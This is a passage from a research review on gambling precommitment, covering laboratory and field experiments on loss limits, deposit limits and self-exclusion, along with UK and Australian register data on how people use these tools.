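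Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", meaning that people expect a soft limit to hold them as well as a hard one. That may be right, but if enforcement makes no difference to entry, it may not be why people enter. Thinking about limits may simply bring to mind an attractive plan with small losses and a chance of a big win. The higher entry rate would then not show that anyone foresaw their own change of mind. A more direct test would let people choose between the Hard Plan and free play, ideally with a charge for the Hard Plan.

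Either way, the limits led more people to gamble. The experiment is therefore more relevant to deposit limits, which a customer may use to gamble with less worry, than to bans.

### Soft limits among traders and lottery customers

Heimer and colleagues found a similar reversal among people risking their own money. They studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage between 2013 and 2015, most of whom bet on currency movements, usually with borrowed money. The brokerage required a loss limit and a gain limit on every trade but let customers move these limits at any time.

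Loss-exit was the most common type of plan for 46 per cent of traders, and gain-exit for 32 per cent. Of the 15.6 million trades, 39 per cent had loss-exit plans and 34 per cent had gain-exit plans. When a trade was losing, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they usually closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. By the time they closed their trades, their loss limits were typically wider than their gain limits.

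This is a useful check, but a weaker test than the experiment. A trader may have had good reasons to revise a limit, although half of the trades lasted less than four hours, which left little time for news to arrive. Traders also knew they could move their limits, and someone who sets a tight loss limit expecting to move it hasn't planned to stop there.

Soft limits did better in an experiment with 1,527 customers of France's national lottery operator. In *Hard vs. soft commitments*, Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024) asked them to inflate a simulated balloon. Players chose a number of pumps from 1 to 64, and each pump earned €0.15 but added 1/64 to the chance that the balloon would burst and pay nothing. After five rounds, 724 players could set a maximum for the next five, knowing it had a 25 per cent chance of being binding.

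About a third (35.1 per cent) of the players who were offered the chance to set a limit did so. Fewer than half of these limits were below the player's previous maximum, so only about 15 per cent of those offered a limit clearly restricted themselves. Players whose limits became binding then cut their pumps by about 1.0 on average, from around 20. Players whose limits did not become binding cut their pumps by 0.6, while those who had declined to set a limit increased theirs by 0.6.

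Bettega and colleagues also calculated that enforcing the second group's limits would have reduced the number of pumps by about 2.2. The unenforced limits achieved a little over a quarter of that reduction. Since participants were assigned at random to binding or non-binding limits, the two groups should have set similar ones, so the gap between 1.0 and 2.2 suggests that the data are noisy.

Unenforced limits had some effect here but little in the Soft Plan treatment, probably in part because the French balloon players had no losses to chase. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, and the limit applied to the risk in each round. Heimer and colleagues' participants mostly hit their limits after losing money, when another bet offered a chance to win it back. The balloon players had also chosen to set a limit, whereas everyone in the Soft Plan treatment had to.

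### Should the plan or the play count?

In models like Barberis's, the same weighting of probabilities shapes both plans and play, so Heimer and colleagues do not assume that a plan is right because it came first. To choose between the plan and the play, they used a method from the economists Bernheim, Rangel and Taubinsky, presenting the same decision in another way to see which of the conflicting choices people still made.

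They ran this test with 160 new participants, at 10 cents a round. Each person could take the first bet and see the result, as in the Sequential treatment. Participants then stated the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, counting the round they had just played, instead of being asked whether to bet again. Someone who had lost 10 cents stopped at once if she named 10 cents as her maximum loss, and played at least one more round if she named 20 cents.

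The answers were loss-exit, like the original plans. On average, people who had just lost named a maximum gain 2.36 times their maximum loss, and the ratio was 3.34 for people who had just won. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.60). Heimer and colleagues conclude that welfare should be judged by the plan and that departing from it leaves people worse off.

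They then estimated the costs by simulation. A sophisticated player would pay up to 1.66 times the one-round stake to have her plan enforced. Most naive players who start with a loss-exit plan would lose the equivalent of one to two stakes by entering, or 50 cents to $1 in the main experiment. Because the game is fair, these are losses of satisfaction in the model, not expected losses of money. Heimer and colleagues describe the exercise as illustrative.

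In a separate experiment that supports their conclusion, 148 people chose between $3 for certain, a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of $6 and otherwise $1, and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of $5 and otherwise nothing. Both lotteries are worth $3 on average. The first lottery resembles the results of a loss-exit plan, and the second resembles those of gain-exit play. About three-quarters of participants took a lottery, and 77 per cent of those chose the first. People therefore seem to like the results their plans would produce even when there is no sequence of bets, although these participants were again choosing before they had won or lost anything.

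The re-framing test depends on the new question leaving people's options unchanged. Heimer and colleagues say it does, because participants in both versions could stop or continue after the first round. But in the re-framed version the computer enforced the answers, so participants were settling up to 25 more rounds at once, while those in the Sequential treatment settled only the next bet. These options are different for someone whose preferences shift as she plays. The re-framed version is rather like the Hard Plan treatment started one round late, and the same attraction to long shots could have shaped the limits people set in both.

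Heimer and colleagues also assume that people judge better when they think about totals. They cite research suggesting, plausibly, that compulsive gamblers pay too much attention to earlier results. Still, asking people for the most they are willing to lose may encourage them to name a low figure. No one in this test was more than 10 cents down when they answered, so the test can't show what a person wants after a long losing run.

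The test is therefore good evidence that a single win or loss doesn't erase the preference behind the plan, but weaker evidence that later choices are mistakes. Researchers could test bans in a similar way by asking Anna in week three how much she wants to have gambled by the end of the six months, instead of whether she wants to bet tonight. If she said "nothing", her ban would have the same kind of support as the loss-exit plans.

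### Removing a temptation one expects to resist

All of these experiments concern people who might abandon a plan. In Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model, some people would keep to their plan but still want the temptation removed. To identify them, a researcher has to offer the choice to some of the people who asked not to have it.

In Toussaert (2018), *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, participants ranked three options for a dull number-watching job: having no access to a stranger's story, having the story, and having a free choice. Each participant then had a 50% chance of getting the free choice, regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, a lottery decided, with better odds for the options they had ranked higher. This gave participants a reason to rank honestly, and many who wanted the story removed had to work with it available.

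The 43 people who wanted the story option removed but expected to resist it predicted their own behaviour very well. Only one read the story when she had the choice, compared with over 20 per cent of the other participants. Just three of the 120 participants ranked the options as a simple model of sophisticated present bias predicts, with "no story" first and the other two tied.

Toussaert considered another explanation, that participants thought they might give in, which would produce the same ranking as expecting to resist but find it tiring. The predictions she collected count against this explanation. Participants also did worse at the job when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took some effort.

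Their wish to remove the story was not very strong. Twenty-five of the 43 would give up at least a cent or a minute of extra work to guarantee no story rather than have a free choice, and they valued this at 14 cents on average. Almost as many participants, 41, ranked the free choice first. The experiment therefore shows that some people, but not necessarily most, want protection from a temptation they can resist.

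The result matters most for a gambler who hasn't bet for a year and still renews her ban, because the ban may spare her the effort of resisting the urge to bet.

### Precommitting one bet at a time

A ban settles months of choices at once, but some researchers have studied precommitment in which people decide before each choice whether to restrict it. In *Restricting Temptations*, Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013) offered people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. Participants chose the larger reward more often when they could rule out the smaller one beforehand than when they had to resist it by willpower, and being able to rule it out helped the more impulsive participants more.

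Brevers, Noel and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of precommitment on risk-taking while gambling*, adapted the task for 60 students. On 50 trials, students picked one of four bets. On another 50, they could first cross out the two riskiest bets, which they did 54 per cent of the time. Their average risk score was about 12 per cent lower on the trials that offered this option.

Choosing smaller bets could reduce expected winnings, however. A 400-cent bet won 70 per cent of the time and otherwise lost 200 cents, so it gained 220 cents on average, while a 1,000-cent bet lost 200 on average. If the four bets on the screen were 100, 200, 400 and 600 cents, crossing out the top two removed the two most profitable. The students knew only that larger bets won less often.

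Brevers and colleagues report that students did not take significantly less risk after crossing out the riskier bets than after leaving them available. They suggest that the pause for thought mattered more than the restriction, and note that delay alone reduces risk-taking in other experiments. If so, a short wait before each bet might work as well as a binding choice.

But the scores Brevers and colleagues published don't fit their description of the task. Each score is the amount of the bet multiplied by its rank from 1 to 4. With the two largest bets crossed out, the highest possible score is 700 × 2 = 1,400, yet the average for one group is 1,492. Either they scored these trials differently or there is an error, so the comparison is weak evidence.

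### Small stakes and volunteers without gambling disorder

Heimer and colleagues raised the stakes from 10 to 50 cents and found the same pattern. But the researchers supplied the money, so participants could not lose their own, and this affects how willing people are to gamble. In a side experiment with 59 people, 56 per cent bet when the 10 cents was described as money they already had, and 24 per cent did when they had to choose between a certain 10 cents and an even chance of 20 cents. The differences between the One-Shot, Sequential and Hard Plan treatments persisted when the wording changed, so they are more reliable than the entry rates.

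None of these studies recruited people because they had a gambling problem, so their samples are very different from people who have asked every casino in the country to turn them away. In Brevers and colleagues' sample, nobody scored in the range for probable pathological gambling, and only four students gambled weekly. The French sample consisted of real customers, but they qualified if they had played even one lottery game in the past year.

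Such volunteers can still show that plans and play can conflict without an addiction. People with no known gambling problem and a few dollars at stake planned to stop when losing, while similar people kept betting. An attempt to bet during a ban therefore doesn't prove that someone has a disorder.

These experiments can't show how common or how strong the conflict is among self-excluders, or whether the same remedies would help them. Brevers and colleagues cite an experiment in which occasionally having to stop a response made people with few gambling problems more cautious, but not those with many. Heimer and colleagues' task also took only about nine minutes, so participants couldn't go home, think about their losses for a week and decide whether they still wanted the limit.

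## Field experiments that offer bettors limits or pay them to bet less

Unlike the laboratory studies, field experiments follow people who bet their own money in their own accounts for weeks at a time. In the most informative one, *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) offered frequent American sports bettors a payment for betting less and asked how much they valued the offer.

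Participants had to bet on sports at least once a week and have staked at least $100 in the past month. They linked their betting accounts to the study, so the researchers could see nearly every bet. The main analysis covers 444 people, who answered three surveys over two months in 2024. Before the study, the median participant staked $153 a week, and more than a quarter staked over $1,000.

### How a bonus can measure a wish to bet less

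Someone who accepts money for betting less may just want the money. To find out whether she also wants to change, a researcher has to subtract what the money alone is worth to her from the value she places on the whole offer.

Brown and colleagues told each participant about a "Bet Less Bonus" for the next 30 days. It paid $6 for every $10 by which she cut her average daily betting below a personal benchmark, set slightly above her recent average. Cutting $10 a day adds up to $300 over 30 days, so the bonus paid 2 cents for each dollar not bet, with a maximum bonus of $90.

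Suppose Anna's benchmark is $50 a day, or $1,500 for the 30 days. She predicts she will bet $1,400 without the bonus and $1,100 with it. If she bets $1,100, she will be $400 under her benchmark and receive $8.

If she is content with how she bets, the bonus is worth less than $8 to her, because she gives up $300 of betting to get it. The bets she gives up are worth between almost nothing and almost 2 cents per dollar staked, since she would keep any bet worth more than that. At an average of 1 cent per dollar, they are worth $3 in total. The bonus is therefore worth $5 to her, and she should prefer any unconditional payment above $5.

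If she expects to bet more than she now thinks sensible, the bonus is worth more to her because it also encourages her to bet less later, as she wants. Suppose she would choose the bonus over any unconditional payment below $8. The extra $3 is what she would pay to bet $300 less, or 1 cent per dollar. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) used this method with gym members and called the extra amount the behaviour change premium. Stanford IFDM's policy brief on the betting study, *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), compares the bonus to a swear jar.

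To find out how much each participant valued the bonus, the researchers asked them to choose repeatedly between it and fixed payments of different sizes. They told participants that one of these choices might count, and for 0.5 per cent of participants one did. The researchers randomly assigned whether everyone else got the bonus, so that they could measure its effect on betting.

Among the 352 participants whose predicted betting fell within the range where the bonus applied, the bonus should have been worth an average of $15.72 for the money alone. On average, they valued it at $17.58, which is $1.86, or 12 per cent, more. They expected the bonus to reduce their betting by an average of $274, so they were willing to pay about 0.7 cents for each dollar of that reduction.

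The premium is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It may reflect a mix of a few people who badly want to change and many who don't. One participant in five said they bet too much, but only 2 per cent said one reason they bet was that they couldn't stop themselves, even though they wished they could bet less. That answer comes closest of any in the survey to describing a desire the bettor would rather not have.

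The premium is a price for a change in behaviour, so a bettor who simply plans to spend less next month would pay it, whatever she thinks of her own desires. The bonus also leaves the betting sites open. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a gambler who resists temptation every evening would pay to have it removed. The bonus doesn't remove it, and she expects no change in her betting, so this method would largely fail to detect her preference.

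The bonus cut betting by 34 per cent while it lasted, and participants' own reports showed no sign that they had switched to other gambling. The researchers found no significant effect in the month after it ended, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

### Mistaken beliefs and divided desires

Participants expected, on average, to break even, but they lost 7.5 cents per dollar bet. That error is about ten times the 0.7 cents they would pay to bet a dollar less, and Brown and colleagues conclude that overoptimism is the main reason for protecting these bettors from themselves.

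The error was largest among bettors with a high share of parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. They overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than bettors with a low share. The error varied a lot between people, even after the researchers allowed for luck. About 9 per cent were too pessimistic, and 10 per cent overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar.

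This suggests that mistaken beliefs may matter more than divided desires, at least for bettors like these. But the premium only measures conflicts that bettors recognize. If Anna believes she will break even, both when she values the bonus and when she bets, her mistake costs her money without creating a conflict between what she wants at those two times. She would pay no premium and see no reason to ask for a ban. The people who lose most through overoptimism could therefore be among the least likely to ask for help.

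The premium would also be too low if bettors failed to foresee their own lapses. Such naive bettors should underestimate how much they will bet, so Brown and colleagues compared how much participants expected to bet with how much they did bet. Participants slightly overestimated their betting, so the researchers found no evidence of naivety and treated 0.7 cents as the full size of the self-control problem.

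The researchers tried to correct these mistaken beliefs by showing half of the participants how much they had won or lost in the past. This didn't lower their expectations on average, because they already remembered their results fairly well and, if anything, thought they had done worse than they had. They were too optimistic because they expected to do better in the future than they had in the past.

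This would explain why Anna might want a lock even if she had learned from a heavy loss that betting loses money. People can apparently remember their losses and still expect to break even next month, and she may know that her optimism will return. A gambler like this would pay a premium for the bonus too, because she would disagree with her later self about the odds.

Few participants would have wanted a ban. When Brown and colleagues asked participants how much money they would need to stop betting on the linked accounts for 30 days, the median answer was $100. An estimated 93 per cent valued betting at more than their overoptimism cost them, which suggests that a compulsory ban would make most of them worse off. The researchers advise particular caution with this result because such answers are sensitive to the wording of the question, and giving up betting for a month may differ from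 giving it up for good.

These answers are compatible with the premium, because a person can think her last few bets of the week are a waste of money and still greatly enjoy the rest. If she wanted any restriction, it would be a limit rather than a ban.

### Why the limits were so loose

Brown and colleagues also required half of the participants to set a weekly stake limit with each betting company they used. Anyone who didn't want to be restricted could enter $9,999,999. The researchers provided video instructions, so participants should have been able to find the tool. Participants had to wait through a cooling-off period before they could remove a limit.

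The limits were loose. Among the 200 people who had no trouble finding the right screens, they would have reduced betting by only 3 per cent. Using their model, the researchers calculate an ideal reduction of 7.7 per cent. They multiply the 0.7-cent premium by 11 per cent, which is how much participants said they would cut their betting if it cost one cent more per dollar. The amounts participants called ideal also implied a much bigger cut than 3 per cent.

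Brown and colleagues suggest that people wanted to keep their options open, which economists call a demand for flexibility. Suppose Anna would ideally stake $100 in an ordinary week and $300 in one week out of four, when there are big matches. Without a limit, she stakes $20 more than she wants to every week. A weekly limit of $100 would stop the excess but would also block $200 of betting she wants in the big week. A limit of $300 wouldn't block any betting she wants, but it would save her only $20, in the big week. That would cut her four-week total of $680 by 3 per cent, when she would like to cut it by 12.

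The bonus avoids this problem because it makes each dollar of betting slightly less attractive without forbidding any. Someone can therefore value the bonus and still refuse a tight limit.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Most participants agreed that they found it hard to predict how much they would want to bet in a given week, and many said that this uncertainty had affected their limits. The Stanford IFDM brief states that uncertainty was the main reason people didn't want limits, but the paper calls the evidence suggestive, since the sample was small and few people in it had serious self-control problems.

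Setting a loose limit, or none, is weak evidence that a gambler is happy with her betting. Setting a tight one is much better evidence that she isn't, because participants who showed no wish to bet less almost never set a limit that would restrict them.

The participants were unusual even among people who bet every week. About 96 per cent were men, 82 per cent had a degree, and their average household income was $156,000. They averaged 2.9 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question screening test, compared with 6.8 in a survey of weekly American sports bettors. They had also agreed to let researchers watch their accounts, which most eligible people declined to do.

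When Brown and colleagues gave more weight to participants who resembled the weekly bettors in that survey, the error about returns grew by about half. The premium also grew, but the increase was too small to be sure of. The researchers did not design the study to examine severe gambling problems, so the ratio of ten to one may not hold for people who ask for bans. It could even reverse among gamblers who know the odds but can't stop.

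### Do people accept limits by mistake?

Carrera and colleagues argue that some people who choose to restrict themselves do so by mistake. Economists often treat such choices as proof that people want to be restricted. Suppose 5 per cent of people want a contract that restricts them, and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong option. Then 14 per cent of people accept the contract, 4.5 per cent because they want it and 9.5 per cent by mistake.

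To test whether this happens, they offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment makes sense only for someone who wants to put pressure on herself. They also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if members went fewer than 12 times, and repeated both offers with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

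Depending on the threshold, between 32 and 64 per cent of members chose the contract for more visits, and 27 to 34 per cent chose the contract for fewer visits. Nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold. A member might want help to exercise more or to exercise less, but not both at once, so the high take-up of contracts for more visits is not clear evidence of a strong demand for self-control.

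Members seem to have read the offers correctly. The instructions showed the two contracts together and underlined the differences, and people who expected to go often were more likely to choose the contract for more visits and less likely to choose the other. Carrera and colleagues think some people misjudged what the contracts were worth, while others may have felt some pressure to accept or just liked saying yes.

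Some members learned how often they had really been to the gym, and that members tend to overestimate their future visits. This information reduced take-up of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points but increased the behaviour change premium. One explanation is that people who expect to fail don't want to risk $80. Similarly, a gambler who knows she will try to get round a ban may hesitate to accept one that penalises her if she succeeds.

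Asking for a valuation in dollars handles random error much better than asking for a yes or no. Suppose nobody wants to change, but half of the participants value the bonus $3 too high and half $3 too low. If the researcher offers the bonus at its correct value, half accept it and appear to want help. If the researcher instead averages the participants' valuations, the errors cancel and the result is a premium of zero, which is correct.

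This method works only for averages. In the gym study, 34 per cent of the individual estimates were negative, which would mean those members wanted to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues think most of these were mistakes. The method can therefore show that a group of bettors has some wish to change, but it gives little evidence of whether Anna does.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all go the same way. Gym members put an especially high premium on the first dollar of incentive, as though they liked having an incentive at all. Excluding that dollar cut the estimated premium from $2.01 to $1.20 per dollar of incentive. Brown and colleagues asked for valuations of only one bonus, so they couldn't make the same correction. Their instructions also suggested that participants might choose the bonus because they wanted an extra incentive to bet less, and some participants may have wanted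 to look responsible. But participants tended to dislike risk, which would lower the value of a bonus that depended on their later behaviour. The true premium could be somewhat above or below 0.7 cents, but only a very large error would put it close to 7.5 cents.

The objection applies more to some gambling tools than to others. A new customer who accepts a betting site's suggestion to set a deposit limit is in much the same position as a gym member who accepts a researcher's offer. But someone who finds a national register, proves her identity and chooses six months over ten days has had several chances to notice a mistake.

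*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites 14 studies of contracts with penalties outside gambling, in which take-up ranged from 11 to 73 per cent and averaged 22 per cent. In the paper's own experiment in Mexico City, only 11 per cent of pawnshop borrowers chose a stricter repayment schedule, although it saved money even for borrowers who would have turned it down.

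### Offering deposit limits to bet365 customers

Real gambling companies get much lower take-up when they only invite customers to set a limit. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) describes a trial with 23,592 customers of the online bookmaker bet365 who had no deposit limit. They received up to three pop-up invitations to set one, and some also got an email. Only 861 (3.6 per cent) set a limit.

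The team, which applies behavioural science to public policy, tested whether reminding customers of their own reasons for setting a limit would make the limit more effective. It randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first saw the usual screen, the second could write advice to somebody else who was setting a limit, and the third could give their own reason for setting one. Customers who wrote advice or gave a reason later received it back in text messages. This is a very soft commitment, because customers can ignore a text message without penalty.

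Significantly fewer customers set limits in the two groups that saw the messages, and the researchers found no difference between the groups in how much customers deposited over the next 30 days. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that the extra reading and choices put people off, or that thinking about their reasons for setting a limit made them uncomfortable. If a little more text is enough to deter people, many who ignore the tool may have little or no wish to use it.

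Customers who set limits chose lower ones in the message groups, averaging £2,456 and £2,429, compared with £3,021 in the group with the usual screen. The messages may have encouraged caution, but they also changed who completed the process, so the customers who remained may have been more cautious to begin with. Limits of this size won't restrict many people.

In an earlier trial by the same team, customers set significantly lower limits when the team removed high figures from the list of suggestions. They also deposited between 4 and 18 per cent less, but this difference was not statistically significant. A customer who picks £500 from one list and might have picked £1,000 from another probably has only a vague idea of how much she wants to spend. Her limit is therefore better evidence that she wants some restraint than of how much she wants.

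### A seven-day ban by random assignment

Researchers in France tested how a short ban affects gamblers who haven't asked for one. They recruited 60 online gamblers with moderate scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index and randomly assigned half to exclude themselves from their favourite sites for seven days. An interviewer helped them set up the ban, which they couldn't shorten. The other half gambled as usual.

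Nobody in the banned group reported gambling on other websites during the week. Most described the experience as positive, and 93 per cent thought the tool was useful for protecting gamblers. But none extended the ban when it ended. Many people evidently approve of self-exclusion without wanting it for themselves. This is not surprising, since 58 per cent of the sample had never felt they had a gambling problem.

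After 15 days and again after two months, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in money staked or time spent gambling. With 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also looked only at the last seven days on which each person had gambled. Someone who had cut down from five evenings a week to two, but played as heavily on each, would have looked unchanged.

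The gamblers' attitudes may have changed more than their play. After two months, compared with the control group, those who had been banned felt more able to stop, were less inclined to think they could control the results, and reported less desire to gamble. If a ban weakened the desire to bet, it would help a gambler who wishes she didn't have that desire more than just blocking her bets would. But the evidence that bans reduce desire is weak. Average desire fell by only 0.33 points in the banned group, and most of the gap came from a rise of 1.12 points in the control group. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the chance that one would look significant by luck.

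## Account records of who uses limits and bans, and when

Most people who ask for a limit or a ban do so without a researcher offering them one. National registers list the names of people who have self-excluded and the length of each ban, and betting companies log each customer's bets, deposits and limits.

### How many people have banned themselves

In July 2026, GAMSTOP (2026) had 614,738 people on its UK self-exclusion register for online gambling, up from just over 562,000 at the end of 2025, according to Retail Times. More than half had chosen the longest ban, five years, and about a quarter had chosen the shortest, six months. Far fewer people have banned themselves from gambling in person. The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusions from April 2025 to 2026* lists 9,075 active bans from betting shops and 12,445 from casinos.

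Australia's self-exclusion register opened in August 2023. By 30 June 2026, 65,430 people had signed up, according to ACMA's *BetStop*, the statistics page of the country's communications regulator. Of these, 40,160 had an active ban, a third more than the 30,032 recorded a year earlier in ACMA's *BetStop* (2025). Thirty-eight per cent of those who signed up chose a lifetime ban, and 18 per cent chose the three-month minimum.

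Many people choose long bans, which is some evidence that most requests aren't passing reactions. But people may also choose a long ban in the heat of the moment, as with Anna's six months.

GAMSTOP sign-ups were 16 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before. During an earlier rise, its chief executive, Fiona Palmer, cited continuing gambling harm and greater awareness of the scheme, according to SBC News' *Gamstop records 300k exclusions amid White Paper delay* (2022). A count of sign-ups can't separate these causes, so the growth doesn't show that gamblers feel more conflicted than they used to.

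SBC News (2025) put the number of active GAMSTOP bans at 1 per cent of UK adults. Surveys elsewhere suggest a much lower rate. Bijker, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling*, pooled 11 surveys and estimated that 0.26 per cent of adults had self-excluded, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.43 per cent.

The two rates measure different things, because most of the surveys asked only about the past year, while GAMSTOP counts every ban still in force. The surveys came from Australasia and North America, and most put the question only to some respondents, commonly those who had gambled in the past year. Such a survey would miss the people for whom a ban worked best, such as a woman who banned herself two years ago and hasn't gambled since.

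Self-exclusion is far more common among people with gambling problems. Bijker and colleagues estimate that 15.2 per cent of people in the highest category of the Problem Gambling Severity Index use self-exclusion, compared with 2.5 per cent of those at moderate risk and 0.53 per cent of those at low risk.

### How people who use the tools bet

Operators' records contain information about how people gamble, which registers lack. *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use by Australian Online Gambling* (Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury, 2021) uses records from six Australian betting sites for the year ending in June 2019. The operators selected customers at random, and the researchers kept the 39,853 who had joined before the year began and bet at least once during it.

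Eighty-three per cent of these customers used no tool. The table shows how many used each tool, and how many of those users were among the most intensive quarter of bettors, who typically placed six or more bets on days they bet.

| Tool | Customers who used it | Users in the most intensive quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit limit | 6,313 (15.8%) | 31% |
| Time-out of up to about six months | 624 (1.57%) | 69% |
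| Time-out of about six months to a year | 220 (0.55%) | 66% |
| Ban of one to five years | 64 (0.16%) | 66% |
| Ban of five years or more | 229 (0.57%) | 71% |

If a tool appealed equally to everyone, about 25 per cent of its users would be in the most intensive quarter of gamblers. The share for deposit limits is fairly close to that, and customers who set only a deposit limit gambled much like those who used no tools. The two groups' total deposits differed by about 0.02 standard deviations. Customers who took a time-out or banned themselves deposited about one standard deviation more than either group. They also lost more money, varied their stakes more from day to day, and were younger and more often male.

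The comparison probably understates how heavily this last group had been gambling, because it covers the whole year, including the weeks or months when a time-out or ban kept them from betting. The limit setters' figures are harder to interpret for the same reason, since some of them may have bet more than other customers until they set a limit.

The median limit was nearly the same for every period, at $100 for daily and weekly limits and $108 for monthly limits. A customer with the median daily limit could deposit $3,000 in 30 days, while one with the median monthly limit could deposit $108. Different customers chose different periods, and some may have had good reasons, but many seem to have picked a round number without working out a budget. This is consistent with the Behavioural Insights Team's finding that customers set lower limits when the suggested figures were lower.

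Whether customers set a limit depended heavily on the site. Across the six sites, the share of customers who used limits but no time-out or ban ranged from 1.2 to 36 per cent. In May 2019, a new national rule required operators to make customers either set a limit or state that they didn't want one. Five sites already had some version of this choice. At the sixth, customers set about 36 times as many limits that month as in an average earlier month. Customers at different sites are unlikely to have differed that much in how they felt about their gambling, so a deposit limit is largely evidence of how the site presented the choice.

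Of the 1,013 customers who took a time-out or a ban, 613 also set a deposit limit during the year. Customers who used both limits and time-outs usually set the limit first or did both on the same day, although most of the same-day cases came from one site. A gambler who is learning that a deposit limit doesn't restrain her would use the tools in this order. But the order could also arise because sites prompt everyone to set a limit and leave customers to find time-outs themselves.

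Later data suggest that use of the tools has not grown much. *Setting limits on expectations* (Heirene and Wohl, 2025) describes a follow-up with about 25,000 customers of two sites. Only 8.5 per cent had an active deposit limit in January 2024, and 17 per cent had used any tool in the previous two years. The paper reports an apparent decline in use. That may be right, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8.5 per cent covers customers with a limit in force at one time, while the earlier 15.8 per cent covers everyone who had a limit at any point in a year.

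### Requests after losses and football matches

The timing of a request might help show whether it was a considered wish or a reaction to a bad day. In *Wins, Windfalls and Willpower* (2026), Romero Cortés, Gainsbury and colleagues analysed a year of bets by nearly 25,000 customers of two Australian platforms. The journalist Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports that only about 13 per cent of them used any tool. Customers were more likely both to switch a tool on and to switch one off after a loss, and they used the tools less after a win. Heirene and Gainsbury worked on both this study and the 2024 follow-up, and the samples are so similar that they may overlap, so the low rates of use in the two studies shouldn't count as independent findings.

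Customers were also more likely to bet on the day after a betting day, whether they had won or lost. Edelstein gives the increases as 8.2 per cent after a win and 6.9 per cent after a loss, while *House-Money Effect In Sports Gambling Raises Risks, Study Finds*, an article on GamblingHarm.org, gives 7.8 and 6.4 per cent. The difference hardly matters here, but neither article gives the size of the changes in tool use, which is a bigger limitation.

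At least two explanations fit the finding that losses make people both switch tools on and switch them off. One is that the same people do both. Anna might set a limit after losing on Saturday, then remove it after losing again on Sunday because she wants to win the money back, which would mean her request was unstable. Another is that some customers respond to a loss by restricting themselves, while others remove restrictions they set long ago. In that case, the people making requests might mean them and keep to them.

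To learn why people set limits after a loss, researchers would need to follow each customer. They could compare how long those limits last with how long limits set at other times last. If people remove the post-loss limits much sooner, many were probably passing reactions. If both kinds last equally long, the loss more likely just prompted a request that the person already had reason to make.

Losing days are also very common in betting, so much of the pattern may come from ordinary losses rather than heavy ones like the loss that led Anna to register.

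A request prompted by a loss may still be reflective. A loss can distort a gambler's judgement, but so can a win, so a gambler who wants no limit after winning is not necessarily thinking more clearly. The customers in this study raised their stakes by 41.1 per cent after a winning day. The researchers call this a house-money effect, meaning that people are more willing to risk recent winnings. To learn what gamblers think in a calm moment, a researcher would have to ask them when they had neither won nor lost recently, and people seldom visit a betting site's settings at such times.

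GAMSTOP registrations followed a related pattern during the 2026 World Cup, typically falling while England were playing and rising afterwards, with spikes on the next working day. GAMSTOP reports the same pattern around earlier tournaments. Some of the fall is probably just delay, because people watching a match are busy. But the pattern also fits present bias, since registering during a match means giving up an immediate bet, while registering the next day mostly means giving up later ones.

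The timing of the spikes is modest evidence that registering is not just a passing reaction, because someone who registers on the next working day has had at least a night, and sometimes a weekend, since the match. But GAMSTOP has no record of whether these people bet on the match, let alone whether they lost.

According to Edelstein, the Australian researchers found little sign that deposit limits changed how readily customers came back after a win or a loss. Self-exclusion and time-management tools were more effective. Alerts that customers had passed their own limits made them bet less often, but the bets of those who continued had average odds about 42 per cent higher. Customers chose these tools themselves, so the findings may partly reflect who chose them. The results fit the Soft Plan experiment, in which most people who reached a limit kept playing when nothing stopped them.

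### Raising a limit or ending a ban

Heirene and colleagues found that when customers changed a deposit limit, they most often raised it, less often lowered it, and least often removed it. Customers who made many changes, or who had also used time-outs or bans, were more likely than other limit setters to lower or remove their limits. Heirene and colleagues suggest that these customers may be lowering limits to restrict themselves and removing them to chase losses.

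A customer may raise a limit for reasons other than a lapse in self-control. She may have set it too low at first, or she may want to bet more during a tournament, as the theory about flexibility in Brown and colleagues' experiment would predict. The time of the change would help distinguish these cases from lapses, because an increase a few minutes after the limit has blocked a deposit looks more like temptation than one made when she isn't gambling.

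Such blocked deposits seem fairly common. In surveys by Gambling Research Australia (2022), 26 to 44 per cent of bettors with deposit limits said the limit had stopped them at least once a week, and over 93 per cent found their limits helpful. These limits were evidently much tighter than those in Brown and colleagues' study. But 41 per cent of respondents in one of the surveys had a deposit limit, a far higher share than in the account records, so they may have been unusually keen on limits.

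It would be particularly useful to know how often customers who ask to raise a limit drop the request during the cooling-off period. If most dropped it after a day, that would suggest the wish to deposit more was usually short-lived. Heirene and colleagues' data can't show this because they include only the start, amount and end of each limit. A customer who asked for a higher limit on Saturday night and withdrew the request on Sunday would look the same as one who never asked.

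People rarely cancel bans early. In April 2025, ACMA reported that only around 2 per cent of users of the Australian register had done so. If this means 2 per cent of the 41,612 people who had registered, it is about 830 people. Even if all of them had lifetime bans, they would make up about 5 per cent of everyone who had chosen a lifetime ban.

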